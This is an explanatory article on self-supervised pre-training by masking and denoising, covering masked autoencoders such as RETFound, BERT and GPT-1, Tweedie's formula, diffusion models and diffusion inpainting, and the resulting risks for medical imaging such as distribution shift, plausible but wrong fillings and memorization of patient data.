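# Self-supervised pre-training by inpainting and denoising, and its consequences for the safety of medical and generative models

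## How a model can learn from data that nobody has labelled

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on data, such as photographs, scans or text, that nobody has labelled. A program hides or damages part of each example and trains the network to restore it. Inpainting means filling in a hidden region of an image, and denoising means estimating the clean input from a copy with noise added. Engineers then adapt the trained network to another task for which they have few expert-labelled examples, such as diagnosis, or use it directly to clean or generate images and text. Medical researchers have done both, because hospitals produce images much faster than specialists can label them.

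### Archives without answers

Moorfields Eye Hospital in London has imaging records for 37,401 patients with diabetes seen between 2000 and 2022. They contain 815,468 colour photographs of the retina and 627,133 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. Zhou, Chia and colleagues drew on this archive to train RETFound, a network described in *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* (2023). Some of the labelled collections they tested it on were much smaller. One Chinese set has 1,000 photographs covering 39 conditions, and an Indian set has 470 OCT scans.

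Labels are scarce partly because they take time and money to produce. For example, a panel of three retina specialists settled the grades for MESSIDOR-2, a French collection of retinal photographs. According to *L2GSSL* (2026), which proposes a training method for computed tomography (CT), hospitals routinely accumulate CT archives but have expert-curated labels for only a fraction of them. The doctoral thesis *Multitask Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Images* (2025) adds that privacy rules and legal constraints often hamper annotation and sometimes make a large labelled dataset unfeasible.

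Supervised learning, the usual way to train a diagnostic network, needs a label for every example. For diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, the label is the grade an ophthalmologist gives a photograph on a five-stage scale. The network computes a probability for each grade from the pixel values, using arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters, of which there can be hundreds of millions. A formula called the loss measures how far the output is from the label, and the training program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of these corrections, the network may be able to grade photographs that no expert has graded.

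Self-supervised learning uses the same training procedure but takes the answers from the data itself. If the program hides a square of the photograph, the hidden pixels are the correct answer, and a computer can score the network's attempt without an expert. Researchers call such an exercise a pretext task because its solution is usually of no interest in itself. Moorfields, for example, did not need missing squares of retina redrawn. Researchers assume that a network must compute something about vessels, nerves and lesions to restore the square well, and that this will later help with diagnosis, but they have to check this assumption with labelled cases.

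### The two stages, worked through on a retinal photograph

RETFound's training had two stages. Pre-training, the longer one, used unlabelled images. The program crops each photograph, resizes the crop to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It hides three quarters of the patches at random, leaving 49 visible. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the visible patches into lists of 1,024 numbers. These lists are the representation, a numerical summary that later tasks can use. A smaller part, the decoder, takes the representation and placeholders for the missing patches and predicts the missing pixel values. The loss measures the difference between the predicted and true values. A network of this design is called a masked autoencoder (MAE).

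RETFound's encoder first learned to fill in the hidden parts of about 1.4 million everyday photographs, then did the same with retinal images. The retinal training took about two weeks on eight specialised processors. By the end, the network could redraw the optic nerve and the large vessels from a quarter of the picture.

In the second stage, fine-tuning, the team discarded the decoder, attached a small classifier to the encoder, and continued training on labelled cases of one disease, now with the whole photograph visible. This takes about 70 minutes per 1,000 images on a single, weaker processor. Much of the appeal is that fine-tuning costs less than pre-training, so a clinic with modest means can adapt a model to its own question after a large institution has paid to pre-train it once. Researchers call a large pre-trained network meant to be adapted to many tasks in this way a foundation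 model. Label efficiency refers to how few labelled examples the network needs to reach a given performance.

Fine-tuning changes the encoder as well as the classifier, so a good final score does not show how much the encoder had learned beforehand. A linear probe tests this more directly. The researcher freezes the encoder and trains only a simple classifier on top, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. This classifier can use only information that a weighted sum can extract from the existing representation. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes as a tool for examining a network layer by layer.

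The two tests can give very different results. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, applied both to one network on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs sorted by object. The linear probe classified 73.5% of test images correctly and the fine-tuned network 84.9%. When they shrank the decoder from eight processing blocks to one, the probe fell to 65.5% while fine-tuning stayed at 84.8%. They attribute this to the last layers of an autoencoder specialising in drawing pixels. With a short decoder, the encoder's own last layers take on some of that specialised work. Fine-tuning can retrain those layers, but a probe has to use them as they are. An encoder with a poor probe score may therefore still be useful. Most of the fine-tuned network's accuracy can also be reached without pre-training, since the same architecture scored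 82.5% when trained on the labels alone with a carefully tuned recipe.

### Reading an AUROC

The percentage of correct answers is a misleading measure when a disease is rare. If 95 people in 100 are healthy, a classifier that calls everyone healthy is right 95% of the time. Medical studies therefore often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the classifier gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1.

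Take five patients. Two have the disease, and the classifier gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.4. Three are healthy and score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each sick patient with each healthy one makes six pairs. The patient at 0.9 outranks all three healthy patients. The patient at 0.4 outranks two of them and loses to the one at 0.6. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

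The AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so halving every score would not change it. In this example, a clinic that recalled everyone scoring above 0.5 would catch one sick patient, miss the other and needlessly alarm one healthy person, even though the AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC also depends on which patients it is measured on. After fine-tuning on photographs from one Indian collection, RETFound reached an AUROC of 0.943 on unseen images from that collection and 0.738 on the French MESSIDOR-2 images. Such a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift.

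### Using the encoder, or using the picture

A network trained to restore images gives an engineer both the representation that its encoder computes and the image that its decoder produces. Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) evaluated the two separately in *Context Encoders*, an early study of inpainting as a training task. They fine-tuned the encoder to classify images and to find and outline objects, and they checked whether the decoder filled large holes with realistic content. They also noted that a hole usually has several equally plausible fillings. Some restorations by the masked autoencoder of He and colleagues likewise make sense as scenes but differ from the real photograph.

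Errors in the reconstructed image are almost harmless when only the encoder will be used. RETFound's decoder was removed before the network graded any eye disease, so a vessel drawn in the wrong place could not reach a clinician. The classification can still be wrong, because the representation may omit a faint lesion or carry traces of the camera model that the classifier then uses as if they were signs of disease. Researchers can count such mistakes by comparing the output with expert labels, provided that the labelled patients resemble the ones the clinic will see.

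When the restored image is itself the product, a plausible filling that removes or adds a small tumour is a clinical error, and it can look perfectly normal. *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* (2026), a monograph on turning incomplete measurements into images, covers networks that learn to do this without direct access to true images. It is written with scientific and medical settings in mind, where accuracy matters most and true images are scarce. This scarcity is the reason for using the method, but it also makes the method's errors hard to count.

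Generators can also put patients' privacy at risk. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image through many small denoising steps, can produce pictures of patients who do not exist, but it may also reproduce images of real patients if its parameters have stored individual training examples, a fault known as memorization. Encoders pose a subtler privacy risk, because someone may be able to detect that a particular patient's scan was in the training set. The RETFound team controls access to the Moorfields images because patients could be re-identified, but it has released the trained network to the public, so any patient information retained in the parameters could be exposed.

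The same type of network can be put to different uses. *Unsupervised Anatomical Feature Learning via Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which is built to generate images, as a source of features for segmentation, the task of outlining organs or lesions. Other researchers keep the decoder and retrain it with labels so that it draws outlines instead of restoring pixels. The errors to look for therefore depend on whether the user finally receives a grade, an outline or a picture.

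### From denoising autoencoders to masked scans

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a representation and then rebuilds the input from it. By 1987, researchers were using autoencoders to produce clean output from noisy input. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) used denoising to prepare a network for classification, and said they were not trying to build a competitive denoiser. They set randomly chosen pixels in each image to zero, trained the network to fill in the missing values, and then fine-tuned it with labels. On a hard set of rotated handwritten digits over photographic backgrounds, the error rate was 44.5%, against 51.9% for the same procedure without zeroed pixels. On plain digits it was 2.8% against 3.5%. Zeroing pixels brought no improvement on a test of telling convex shapes from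 non-convex ones.

In 2016, Pathak and colleagues trained a network to fill in larger gaps in images than earlier work had used. They removed whole regions, covering up to a quarter of the image, because scattered missing pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours. They did not establish whether a network must reproduce the missing pixels accurately to learn good features.

Language researchers had more success at first. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the OpenAI model now called GPT-1. It learned to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books, and after fine-tuning it beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 language tasks. Later that year, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a Google model trained by hiding 15% of the word pieces in a passage and predicting them from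 the text on both sides, much like the fill-in-the-gap "cloze" tests that date from 1953. The smaller version of BERT, built to match GPT-1 in size, averaged 79.6 on a common set of language tests, compared with 75.1 for GPT-1. But it had also trained on English Wikipedia, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding words. GPT-1 can also write text because it works from left to right, whereas BERT mainly supplies representations.

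Zhou, Sodha and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to three-dimensional medical scans in *Models Genesis*. They distorted pieces of 534 unlabelled chest CT scans by altering their brightness, shuffling nearby pixels, or blanking out the inside or the surroundings of a region, and trained one network to undo all these distortions. They kept only the encoder for classification, and both the encoder and the decoder for segmentation. Pre-training raised the AUROC for telling real blood clots in the lung from false alarms to 0.88, compared with 0.80 for a network trained from scratch. The gain was much smaller on brain tumours in magnetic resonance images, where the overlap between predicted and true outlines rose from 90.2% to 90.6%.

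Kaiming He and colleagues introduced masked autoencoders in 2021. They hid 75% of each image, a far larger share than BERT hides of its text, because a model can otherwise fill in a missing patch too easily by copying from its surroundings. RETFound uses their design, and in 2026 *L2GSSL* still lists restoration among the existing approaches for medical scans.

### What "without labels" leaves out

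The training signal requires no labels, but people still decide which data to use and how to train on it. RETFound's developers chose an archive of patients with diabetes at one London hospital, which supplied about 90% of the photographs. They used a tool to remove everything except the retina, and hid 75% of each photograph but 85% of each OCT scan. The everyday photographs in the first round of training came from ImageNet, which people had assembled by category, although the network never used the categories.

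People also choose the text that a model learns from. Devlin and colleagues used only running text from Wikipedia, without the lists, tables and headers, and Radford and colleagues chose books because they contain long continuous stretches of prose. Zhou, Sodha and colleagues held some scans back from pre-training so that no test image would leak into it. This precaution requires knowing in advance which tests will follow.

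The second stage, fine-tuning, still depends fully on expert judgement. Specialists grade the cases used for it, and the RETFound team also used labelled validation cases to choose which version of the fine-tuned network to keep. The quality of the grading varies. Two experts agreed on the grades in one of the Indian retinopathy collections, but a single clinician may have graded the other, which was used for the 0.943 result above.

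## How the filling-in and denoising tasks work

The loss is the only signal that corrects the network during pre-training, so its form determines what kind of answer the network learns to give. Most image methods use squared error, while most language methods use cross-entropy. These losses lead to very different answers when a gap has several plausible fillings.

### The masked autoencoder

Once a program has cut a photograph into 196 patches, one round of training with the masked autoencoder of He and colleagues goes like this:

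1. Convert each patch into a list of numbers, and add to it a second list that encodes the patch's position.
2. Shuffle the 196 lists and throw away the last 75%. Every patch has the same chance of surviving.
3. Run the encoder on the remaining 49 lists only.
4. Append 147 copies of a placeholder, a single list of numbers that training adjusts like any other parameter. Undo the shuffle so that everything returns to its place, and add the position information again, because the placeholders are otherwise identical.
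5. Run the decoder on all 196 lists. It outputs a value for every pixel and colour channel.
6. Average the squared differences between the predicted and true values over the 147 hidden patches, and shift the parameters of both encoder and decoder to reduce that average.

The program draws a new random mask each time, so one photograph supplies many different exercises.

When the team fed the placeholders into the encoder instead of leaving them out, the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet fell from 73.5% to 59.6% and computation rose 3.3-fold. They point out that such an encoder is pre-trained on inputs full of placeholders but then used on whole photographs, which have none. The team chose to score only the hidden patches purely because scoring every pixel lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. Since the visible patches aren't scored, the decoder draws them badly, and anyone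 who wants a presentable picture has to paste the originals back over them.

Hiding a high share of patches keeps the network from filling them in by copying their neighbours. This shortcut works less often in text because each word carries more meaning. Probe accuracy rose steadily from 54.6% at the lowest share of hidden patches to 73.5% at 75%. Fine-tuned accuracy depended much less on the share, and hiding anywhere from 40% to 80% worked well. The case for hiding 75% is therefore strongest when the encoder will be used frozen, although hiding that many also saves a lot of computing time.

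### Why the fillings are blurred

Consider one hidden pixel near the edge of a blood vessel. Suppose that, among all photographs with exactly these visible surroundings, the pixel is dark (0.2) in half and bright (0.8) in the other half. The network receives the same input either way and has to output one number, a. Its expected squared error is

½(a − 0.2)² + ½(a − 0.8)².

If a hidden pixel has a brightness of 0.2 in half the photographs and 0.8 in the other half, predicting either value gives an average squared error of 0.18. Predicting 0.5 gives the lowest error, 0.09, even though that shade of grey occurs in none of the photographs.

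This holds for any set of possible values. If x is the true value, the expected squared error of an answer a equals the variance of x plus (average of x − a)². The network cannot change the variance, because it comes from the ambiguity of the gap. The second term is zero only when the network answers with the average of all possible fillings, weighted by their probability given what is visible. This average is called the conditional mean.

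The averaging happens pixel by pixel. If a thin vessel could run through either of two places, the best output under squared error shows two faint vessels or a smear, even though no eye looks like that. The problem is worse for rare findings. If a bright deposit (1.0) appears at some spot in one of every ten photographs with the same surroundings, and ordinary retina (0.4) appears there in the other nine, the best output is 0.46, which a person would read as ordinary retina.

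Kaiming He and colleagues found that the restored pictures were blurrier when they hid large blocks, which left more of the content uncertain. The pictures were sharper when they kept one patch in every four on a regular grid, so that each gap had a visible neighbour. Both patterns produced worse features than hiding random patches. With 75% hidden, the probe scored 63.9% for blocks and 66.0% for the grid, against 73.5% for random patches. The sharpness of the restored pictures is therefore a poor guide to the encoder's quality.

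### Predicting words

For each gap, a language model outputs a probability for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, so it does not have to average the candidates. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the original word. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

Suppose the missing word in "The scan showed a ___" is "fracture" 60% of the time, "mass" 30% and "cyst" 10%. A model that outputs exactly these probabilities has an expected loss of 0.90 (using natural logarithms). If it outputs 90%, 5% and 5%, the expected loss is 1.26, because its loss is high whenever the word is "mass". Equal thirds give 1.10. The true probabilities give the lowest possible expected loss. If p stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's, the extra loss from using q is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over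 all words. Since ln u is never greater than u − 1, the sum of p × ln(q/p) is at most the sum of (q − p), which is zero because both sets add up to 1. The extra loss is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p.

A model trained with squared error learns to predict a single compromise between the possible answers, while one trained with cross-entropy learns a probability for each. BERT, which fills in hidden words, and GPT-1, which predicts the next word, are both trained with cross-entropy, but their probabilities have different uses. BERT's loss scores each hidden word separately. If a report ends "died of a ___ ___", the missing words might be "myocardial infarction" or "pulmonary embolism", and a program that picked each word separately could produce "myocardial embolism". GPT-1 bases its probabilities for the second word on the first. Multiplying the probabilities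 of successive words gives the probability of a whole passage, and sampling one word after another produces new text.

A decoder can also fill in missing image patches by choosing from a fixed set of visual codes, much as a language model chooses from a vocabulary. Kaiming He and colleagues tested this with codes produced by another network and a cross-entropy loss, and accuracy after fine-tuning was 85.3%. Predicting pixels with squared error gave 84.9%, or 85.4% when they normalized each patch by its own mean and standard deviation. The choice of loss therefore made almost no difference to fine-tuned accuracy here.

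### Denoising and Tweedie's formula

The denoising task makes every pixel unreliable instead of removing some completely, as hiding a patch does. It usually adds Gaussian noise, which is random numbers drawn from a bell curve, so the observed value is y = x + noise, where x is the clean value. Because the program adds the noise itself, it knows x and can train the network to minimise the squared difference between the network's output and x. By the argument above, the best possible output is the average of all the clean values that could have led to y.

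Tweedie's formula gives this average without any reference to the clean data:

best estimate = y + (noise variance) × (slope of log p(y)).

Here p(y) is the density of the noisy values, meaning how common values near y are. The slope is positive where larger values are more common and negative where they are rarer. The formula therefore moves each observation towards more common values, and moves it further when the noise is stronger. *Uncertainty in a Single Pass* (2026) traces this formula to work by Robbins in 1956 and Efron in 2011, and derives similar ones for a newer type of generator.

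The proof starts from the density p(y), which is the sum, over every clean value x, of the probability of x times the height at y of a bell curve centred on x. Differentiating the bell curve with respect to y multiplies it by (x − y)/(noise variance). Dividing the derivative of p(y) by p(y) gives the slope of log p(y) and turns the sum into an average over the clean values that could have produced y. The slope is therefore ((average of x given y) − y)/(noise variance), which rearranges to the formula.

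For example, suppose x comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), the noise variance is 1, and we observe y = 2. Variances of independent quantities add, so y follows N(0,2). The logarithm of that density is −y²/4 plus a constant, so its slope is −y/2, which is −1 at y = 2. The estimate of x is therefore 2 + 1 × (−1) = 1.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before seeing y, the best guess for x is 0, with variance 1. The observation alone gives an estimate of 2, also with variance 1. The two are equally reliable, so the combined estimate is halfway between them, at 1. A companion formula gives the remaining variance as the noise variance times (1 + noise variance × the second derivative of log p(y)). The second derivative here is −1/2, so the remaining variance is 1/2, which also matches the result from Bayes' rule.

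In medical imaging the clean x is often missing, because every scan has some noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains how Stein's unbiased risk estimator can estimate a denoiser's squared error from noisy data alone. For a single number, the estimate is (output − y)² + 2 × (noise variance) × (how fast the output changes as y changes) − (noise variance). In the example, the best denoiser halves y, so the estimate becomes y²/4 + 1 − 1. Since y² averages 2, the estimate averages 1/2, which equals the true error. The method requires Gaussian noise with a known variance, and the noise in hospital scans may not meet these conditions.

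### What a good denoiser has learned about the data

Tweedie's formula can also be rearranged to give the slope of log p(y): subtract y from the denoiser's output and divide by the noise variance. For an image, this slope has one component per pixel and points in the direction of the small change that would increase the noisy image's probability fastest. A denoiser that is right everywhere therefore gives the slope of the log density everywhere. These slopes determine the density up to a constant factor, just as the slope of the ground at every point determines the relative heights. The constant factor follows from the fact that probabilities add up to 1.

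Pascal Vincent, who had earlier worked on denoising autoencoders, proved the corresponding result about training in 2011. Nobody can compute the true slope for photographs, because nobody has a formula for their density. But for each training pair, the program can compute (x − y)/(noise variance), because it knows both x and y. The average of this quantity over all the clean images that could have produced y is the true slope, and training with squared error moves the network's output towards this average. As Lai and colleagues present the theorem, the loss computed on these pairs differs from the loss computed on the unknown slope only by a constant that does not depend on the network, so both have the same best solution. *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012) showed that a related type of autoencoder also estimates the direction in which the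 density rises fastest.

In practice, a denoiser needs to be trained at more than one noise level. Suppose the clean value is always −1 or +1, with equal probability, and we observe y = 0.5. If the noise variance is 0.25, the best estimate of the clean value is 0.96, which is close to +1. If the noise variance is 4, the best estimate is 0.12, because the observation hardly distinguishes between the two values. Heavy noise smooths the density until only its broad outline remains, and a generator trained only on heavy noise produces blurry images. Light noise preserves the detail, but the noisy training examples all lie close to real images, so the network's slopes are unreliable in the empty regions between them. A network that denoises well at every level captures both the outline and the detail. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) notes that a single network can handle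 every level if it takes the noise level as an additional input.

All this describes an ideal denoiser. A real one is most accurate on the kinds of images it has seen often, so it is likely to be less accurate on unusual anatomy or a rare disease. "The data" here means the population that the images came from, not the training set. A denoiser that fit a finite training set perfectly would return the training images themselves.

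### The diffusion model

A diffusion model uses such a denoiser to make new images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this could produce images of high quality. They define 1,000 steps, and each one shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise. The variance of the added noise, written βₜ for step t, rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. A program can jump directly to any step:

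xₜ = aₜ × x₀ + bₜ × ε,

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is noise with variance 1 in every pixel, aₜ² is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t, and bₜ² = 1 − aₜ². At step 500, the image is down to about 28% of its original strength, and by step 1,000 to about 0.6%, so hardly anything except noise remains.

Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random training image x₀.
2. Pick a random step t between 1 and 1,000.
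3. Draw fresh noise ε and compute xₜ.
4. Give the network xₜ and t, and have it predict ε.
5. Compute the squared difference between the predicted and the true ε, and shift the parameters to reduce it.

Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, since xₜ and ε together determine x₀, but the team reports that predicting x₀ directly gave worse images early in their experiments. They derived their loss from a bound on the probability that the model assigns to the training images. The derived loss has a different weight at each noise level, and they simplified it by dropping the weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this improved the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, from 13.51 to 3.17 (lower is better). The bound became slightly worse, going from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per pixel value. They preferred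 the version that made better images, as most users of an image generator would, but a model that makes better-looking images does not necessarily estimate more accurately how common different images are.

To generate an image:

1. Fill the whole frame with random noise and call it xₜ, with t = 1,000.
2. Have the network predict the noise in xₜ.
3. Subtract a small part of the predicted noise, rescale, and add a little fresh noise z: xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − (βₜ/bₜ) × predicted noise)/√(1 − βₜ) + √βₜ × z.
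4. Lower t by one and return to step 2. At t = 1, leave out the fresh noise and output the result.

*Tutorial on Diffusion Models for Imaging and Vision* (2024) writes the same update as a weighted sum of the current noisy image and the network's estimate of the clean one, which makes it easier to see how far each step moves toward the estimate. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the weights at step 500 are about 0.994 for the noisy image and about 0.003 for the estimate. At the final step they are 0 and 1, so the output is the network's last estimate.

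The sampler produces sharp images even though the network learns by squared error, which leads to averages. The network's estimates of the clean image are blurry when the noise is heavy, but the sampler moves only a tiny distance towards each estimate and then adds random noise. In the example with −1 and +1, the first estimates are all near 0. The random noise soon pushes the running value to one side, later estimates move further towards that side, and the process ends near −1 or +1. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a particle-physics paper, offers a similar explanation of why diffusion models give better samples than variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator. Each small step requires only the mean of a distribution with a single peak, which the mean describes well.

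Generating an image this way is slow because the network has to run 1,000 times in sequence. Lai and colleagues describe later samplers that need far fewer steps, and other networks trained to approximate the whole process in a few steps or even one.

### Filling a hole with a diffusion model

A diffusion model trained only to generate whole images can also do inpainting. *RePaint* (Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) changes the sampling loop and leaves the network as it was. The image starts as noise, and each step produces a slightly cleaner version as usual. The program then takes the real pixels from outside the hole, adds the amount of noise that belongs to that step, and pastes them over the generated ones. The next step starts from this combined image, so the real surroundings influence what appears in the hole. The method works for a hole of any shape, whereas networks trained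 specifically for inpainting can do badly on shapes that were not in their training data.

(The formula printed in the *RePaint* paper gives the pasted pixels the noise level of step t. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), which applies the method to dead regions of a particle detector, uses the level of step t − 1. This matches the generated part, and it means that the final step returns the real pixels exactly.)

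Pasting alone gives disappointing results. In one example, the hole covered part of a dog, and the model filled it with fur that had the right texture but made no sense as part of the animal. Lugmayr and colleagues explain that the program adds noise to the real pixels without accounting for what the model is generating in the hole, so every paste introduces a new mismatch, and the later steps are too small to repair it. To fix this, the program adds noise to the combined image to return it to an earlier step, denoises it again, and repeats this several times before moving on. The benefit levelled off at about ten repetitions, and each repetition adds to the running time.

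*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Image Inpainting of Cell Distributions* (2023) used this procedure to replace regions spoiled by artefacts in images of human brain cells, without retraining the model for inpainting. *RePaint* evaluated its fillings by asking people which of two looked more realistic and by computing a measure of perceptual distance. These tests suit ordinary photographs, but they don't measure whether a filling contains as many cells as were actually there, which a pathologist would want to know.

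When the hole is ambiguous, a masked autoencoder returns something close to the average of the possible fillings, while a diffusion model returns one of them at random and may return another on a second run. In the vessel-edge example, a diffusion model that had learned the odds perfectly would output 0.2 half the time and 0.8 half the time. It would be exactly right in half the cases and off by 0.6 in the rest, for an average squared error of 0.18, compared with 0.09 for the blurred answer. In general, a random draw from the correct distribution has twice the expected squared error of the average. A sharper picture can therefore be further from the truth, and unlike blur, the error isn't visible in the picture. Comparing several runs reveals some of the uncertainty, but only as far as the model has learned the odds correctly.

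### What the loss leaves out

These formulas compare the network's output with the hidden pixels, the added noise or the missing word. They weigh every pixel or word alike and contain no term for truth, diagnosis or harm. The correct answer is available during training, but not when the model later fills a gap in a new patient's scan. The model then has to rely on which fillings were common in its training data. He and colleagues caution that their method will reproduce the biases of its training data and may generate content that does not exist.

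Weighting every pixel equally can penalise a slight change in brightness more than a missing haemorrhage. Suppose a single-channel medical photograph has pixel values from 0 to 1, and one of the hidden patches contains a haemorrhage four pixels in size. If the model leaves out the haemorrhage, with an error of 0.5 in each pixel, the total squared error rises by 4 × 0.25 = 1. If it makes all 37,632 hidden pixels too bright by 0.01, which nobody would notice, the total rises by about 3.8, almost four times as much.

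The loss for text also ignores how much a word matters medically. If a language model gives the correct word a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61, whether the word is "the" or the "no" in "no evidence of bleeding". Developers could give haemorrhages or negations a greater weight in the loss, but an expert would first have to mark where they are, and self-supervised pre-training is meant to avoid that work.

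## Theory: which features a prediction task rewards

Pre-training rewards an encoder for learning diagnostic features only if they also help it restore images. Several groups have derived when this happens, mostly for networks and data simple enough to analyse exactly. Their results help explain why an encoder can learn more from filling in hidden parts of an image than from copying the whole image, and they give conditions under which pre-training reduces the number of labels needed. None of the theorems covers a network as complicated as RETFound trained on real scans.

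### What copying the whole picture rewards

An ordinary autoencoder receives the whole image and is trained to rebuild it from a short list of numbers. If the network is linear, meaning that every output is a weighted sum of the inputs, the best solution is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most. A direction is a fixed pattern of weights over the pixels, and each image's score measures how strongly it contains that pattern. The more this score varies between images, the more keeping it reduces the reconstruction error.

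Patterns that vary a lot need not be useful for recognising objects. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) trained a classifier with labels on filtered versions of TinyImagenet, a set of small everyday photographs. The classifier reached 45% accuracy when they kept only the highest-variance directions, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when they kept only an overlapping set of the lowest-variance directions, which held about 20%. The details that distinguish one object from another therefore contributed little to the pixel error.

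They also found that autoencoders learn the high-variance directions first and the others far more slowly. They then trained some autoencoders only to reconstruct images and others to classify them as well. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet ranged from 50% to almost 90%, so an engineer who monitors only that error would miss the difference.

The mismatch depends on the images. For images without a background, a representation one fifth the size of the input served both purposes well. Backgrounds, finer categories and higher resolution all made the mismatch worse. Diagnosis often requires fine distinctions at high resolution, so it may be one of the difficult cases.

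### What masked prediction rewards

Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, compared full reconstruction with masked prediction on artificial data. Each example has d numbers, which one can think of as pixels. Pixel i has the value

xᵢ = √(β/d) × λ × uᵢ + √γᵢ × zᵢ.

Here λ is a hidden quantity that differs between examples, such as the severity of a disease. The weight uᵢ determines how strongly λ affects pixel i, and β sets the overall strength of the signal. The last term is noise, drawn separately for every pixel and example, and its variance γᵢ differs between pixels. The pixels are correlated only through λ, so a useful encoder should find the direction u.

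Their network reduces each example to a single number. In the masked version, the program hides each pixel with probability ρ and scores only the hidden ones. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each pixel on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of pixels elsewhere. Let r be the direction that a linear network uses, scaled so that its squared weights add up to 1. The part of the loss that rewards a choice of r is then proportional to:

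- rᵀΣr for full reconstruction;
- ρ(1 − ρ) × rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r for masked prediction.

The first expression is the total variance along r. The second leaves out the diagonal and includes only covariance between different pixels, because a hidden pixel cannot help predict itself. The factor ρ(1 − ρ) is the probability that one given pixel is hidden while another is visible.

In an example with three pixels, the first two have variance 1 and covariance 0.8, and the third is independent of both and has variance 4. The shared direction puts a weight of 1/√2 on each of the first two pixels. Its total variance is ½ × (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8) = 1.8, of which the covariance contributes ½ × (2 × 0.8) = 0.8.

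| Direction | Reward for full reconstruction | Reward for masked prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by pixels 1 and 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 × ρ(1 − ρ) |
| Pixel 3 alone | 4 | 0 |

A network with room for only one number therefore keeps the isolated pixel under full reconstruction and the shared feature under masked prediction.

The full loss also has a quadratic penalty. If Q is the scale of the network's output, the loss equals penalty × Q² − 2 × reward × Q, plus a constant. The best Q lowers the loss by reward²/penalty. In full reconstruction the penalty equals the reward, so the ranking in the table does not change. In masked prediction the penalty grows when the network relies on noisy pixels. With half the pixels hidden, the shared direction lowers the loss by 0.32, and the network predicts each hidden pixel as 0.8 times its visible partner. Spreading the weight equally over all three pixels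 reduces the reward by only a third, but the loss falls by only 0.05 because the noisy third pixel makes the predictions less accurate.

Adding noise has a different effect from masking. Balestriero and LeCun proved that adding Gaussian noise of equal strength to every input pixel does not help a linear network with a later task. With this noise, a direction with variance v lowers the loss by v²/(v + noise variance), which increases with v. At a noise variance of 1, the isolated pixel in the example still lowers the loss more, by 3.2 compared with 1.16. The proof does not extend to diffusion models, whose networks are nonlinear and train at many noise levels.

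Masking does not always help. In the linear analysis by Balestriero and LeCun, it brought reconstruction closer to classification on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On images of Arabic digits, where the two already agreed well, every mask made of patches larger than one pixel did harm. The best patch size also varied between datasets, and it is difficult to choose without knowing the later task.

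### The recovery theorem and its conditions

Medina Moreira and colleagues proved a theorem about this comparison for large datasets, in which the number of examples n grows in proportion to the number of pixels d. The theorem applies to the linear network with one output number, with the loss averaged over all possible masks. The hidden quantity λ and the weights uᵢ must be normally distributed. The noise variances must average 1, stay above some positive minimum, and have a finite average square. The signal strength β can be any fixed positive number, and ρ can be any fixed value strictly between 0 and 1.

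Under these conditions, there is a finite ratio n/d above which masked prediction almost certainly recovers part of the direction u. More precisely, the squared cosine of the angle between u and every best solution stays above a fixed positive number. Ordinary PCA fails on the same data at every fixed ratio, with a cosine that shrinks to zero, if the noise variances have no upper limit. It also fails if they have an upper limit γ₊ and satisfy two further conditions:

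- β times the average of 1/(γ₊ − γ) is less than 1, which keeps the signal from standing out above the noisiest pixels;
- the average of γ²/(γ₊ − γ)² is infinite, which requires enough pixels with noise close to the limit.

Collecting more examples per pixel does not rescue PCA in these cases, because its objective favours the wrong direction.

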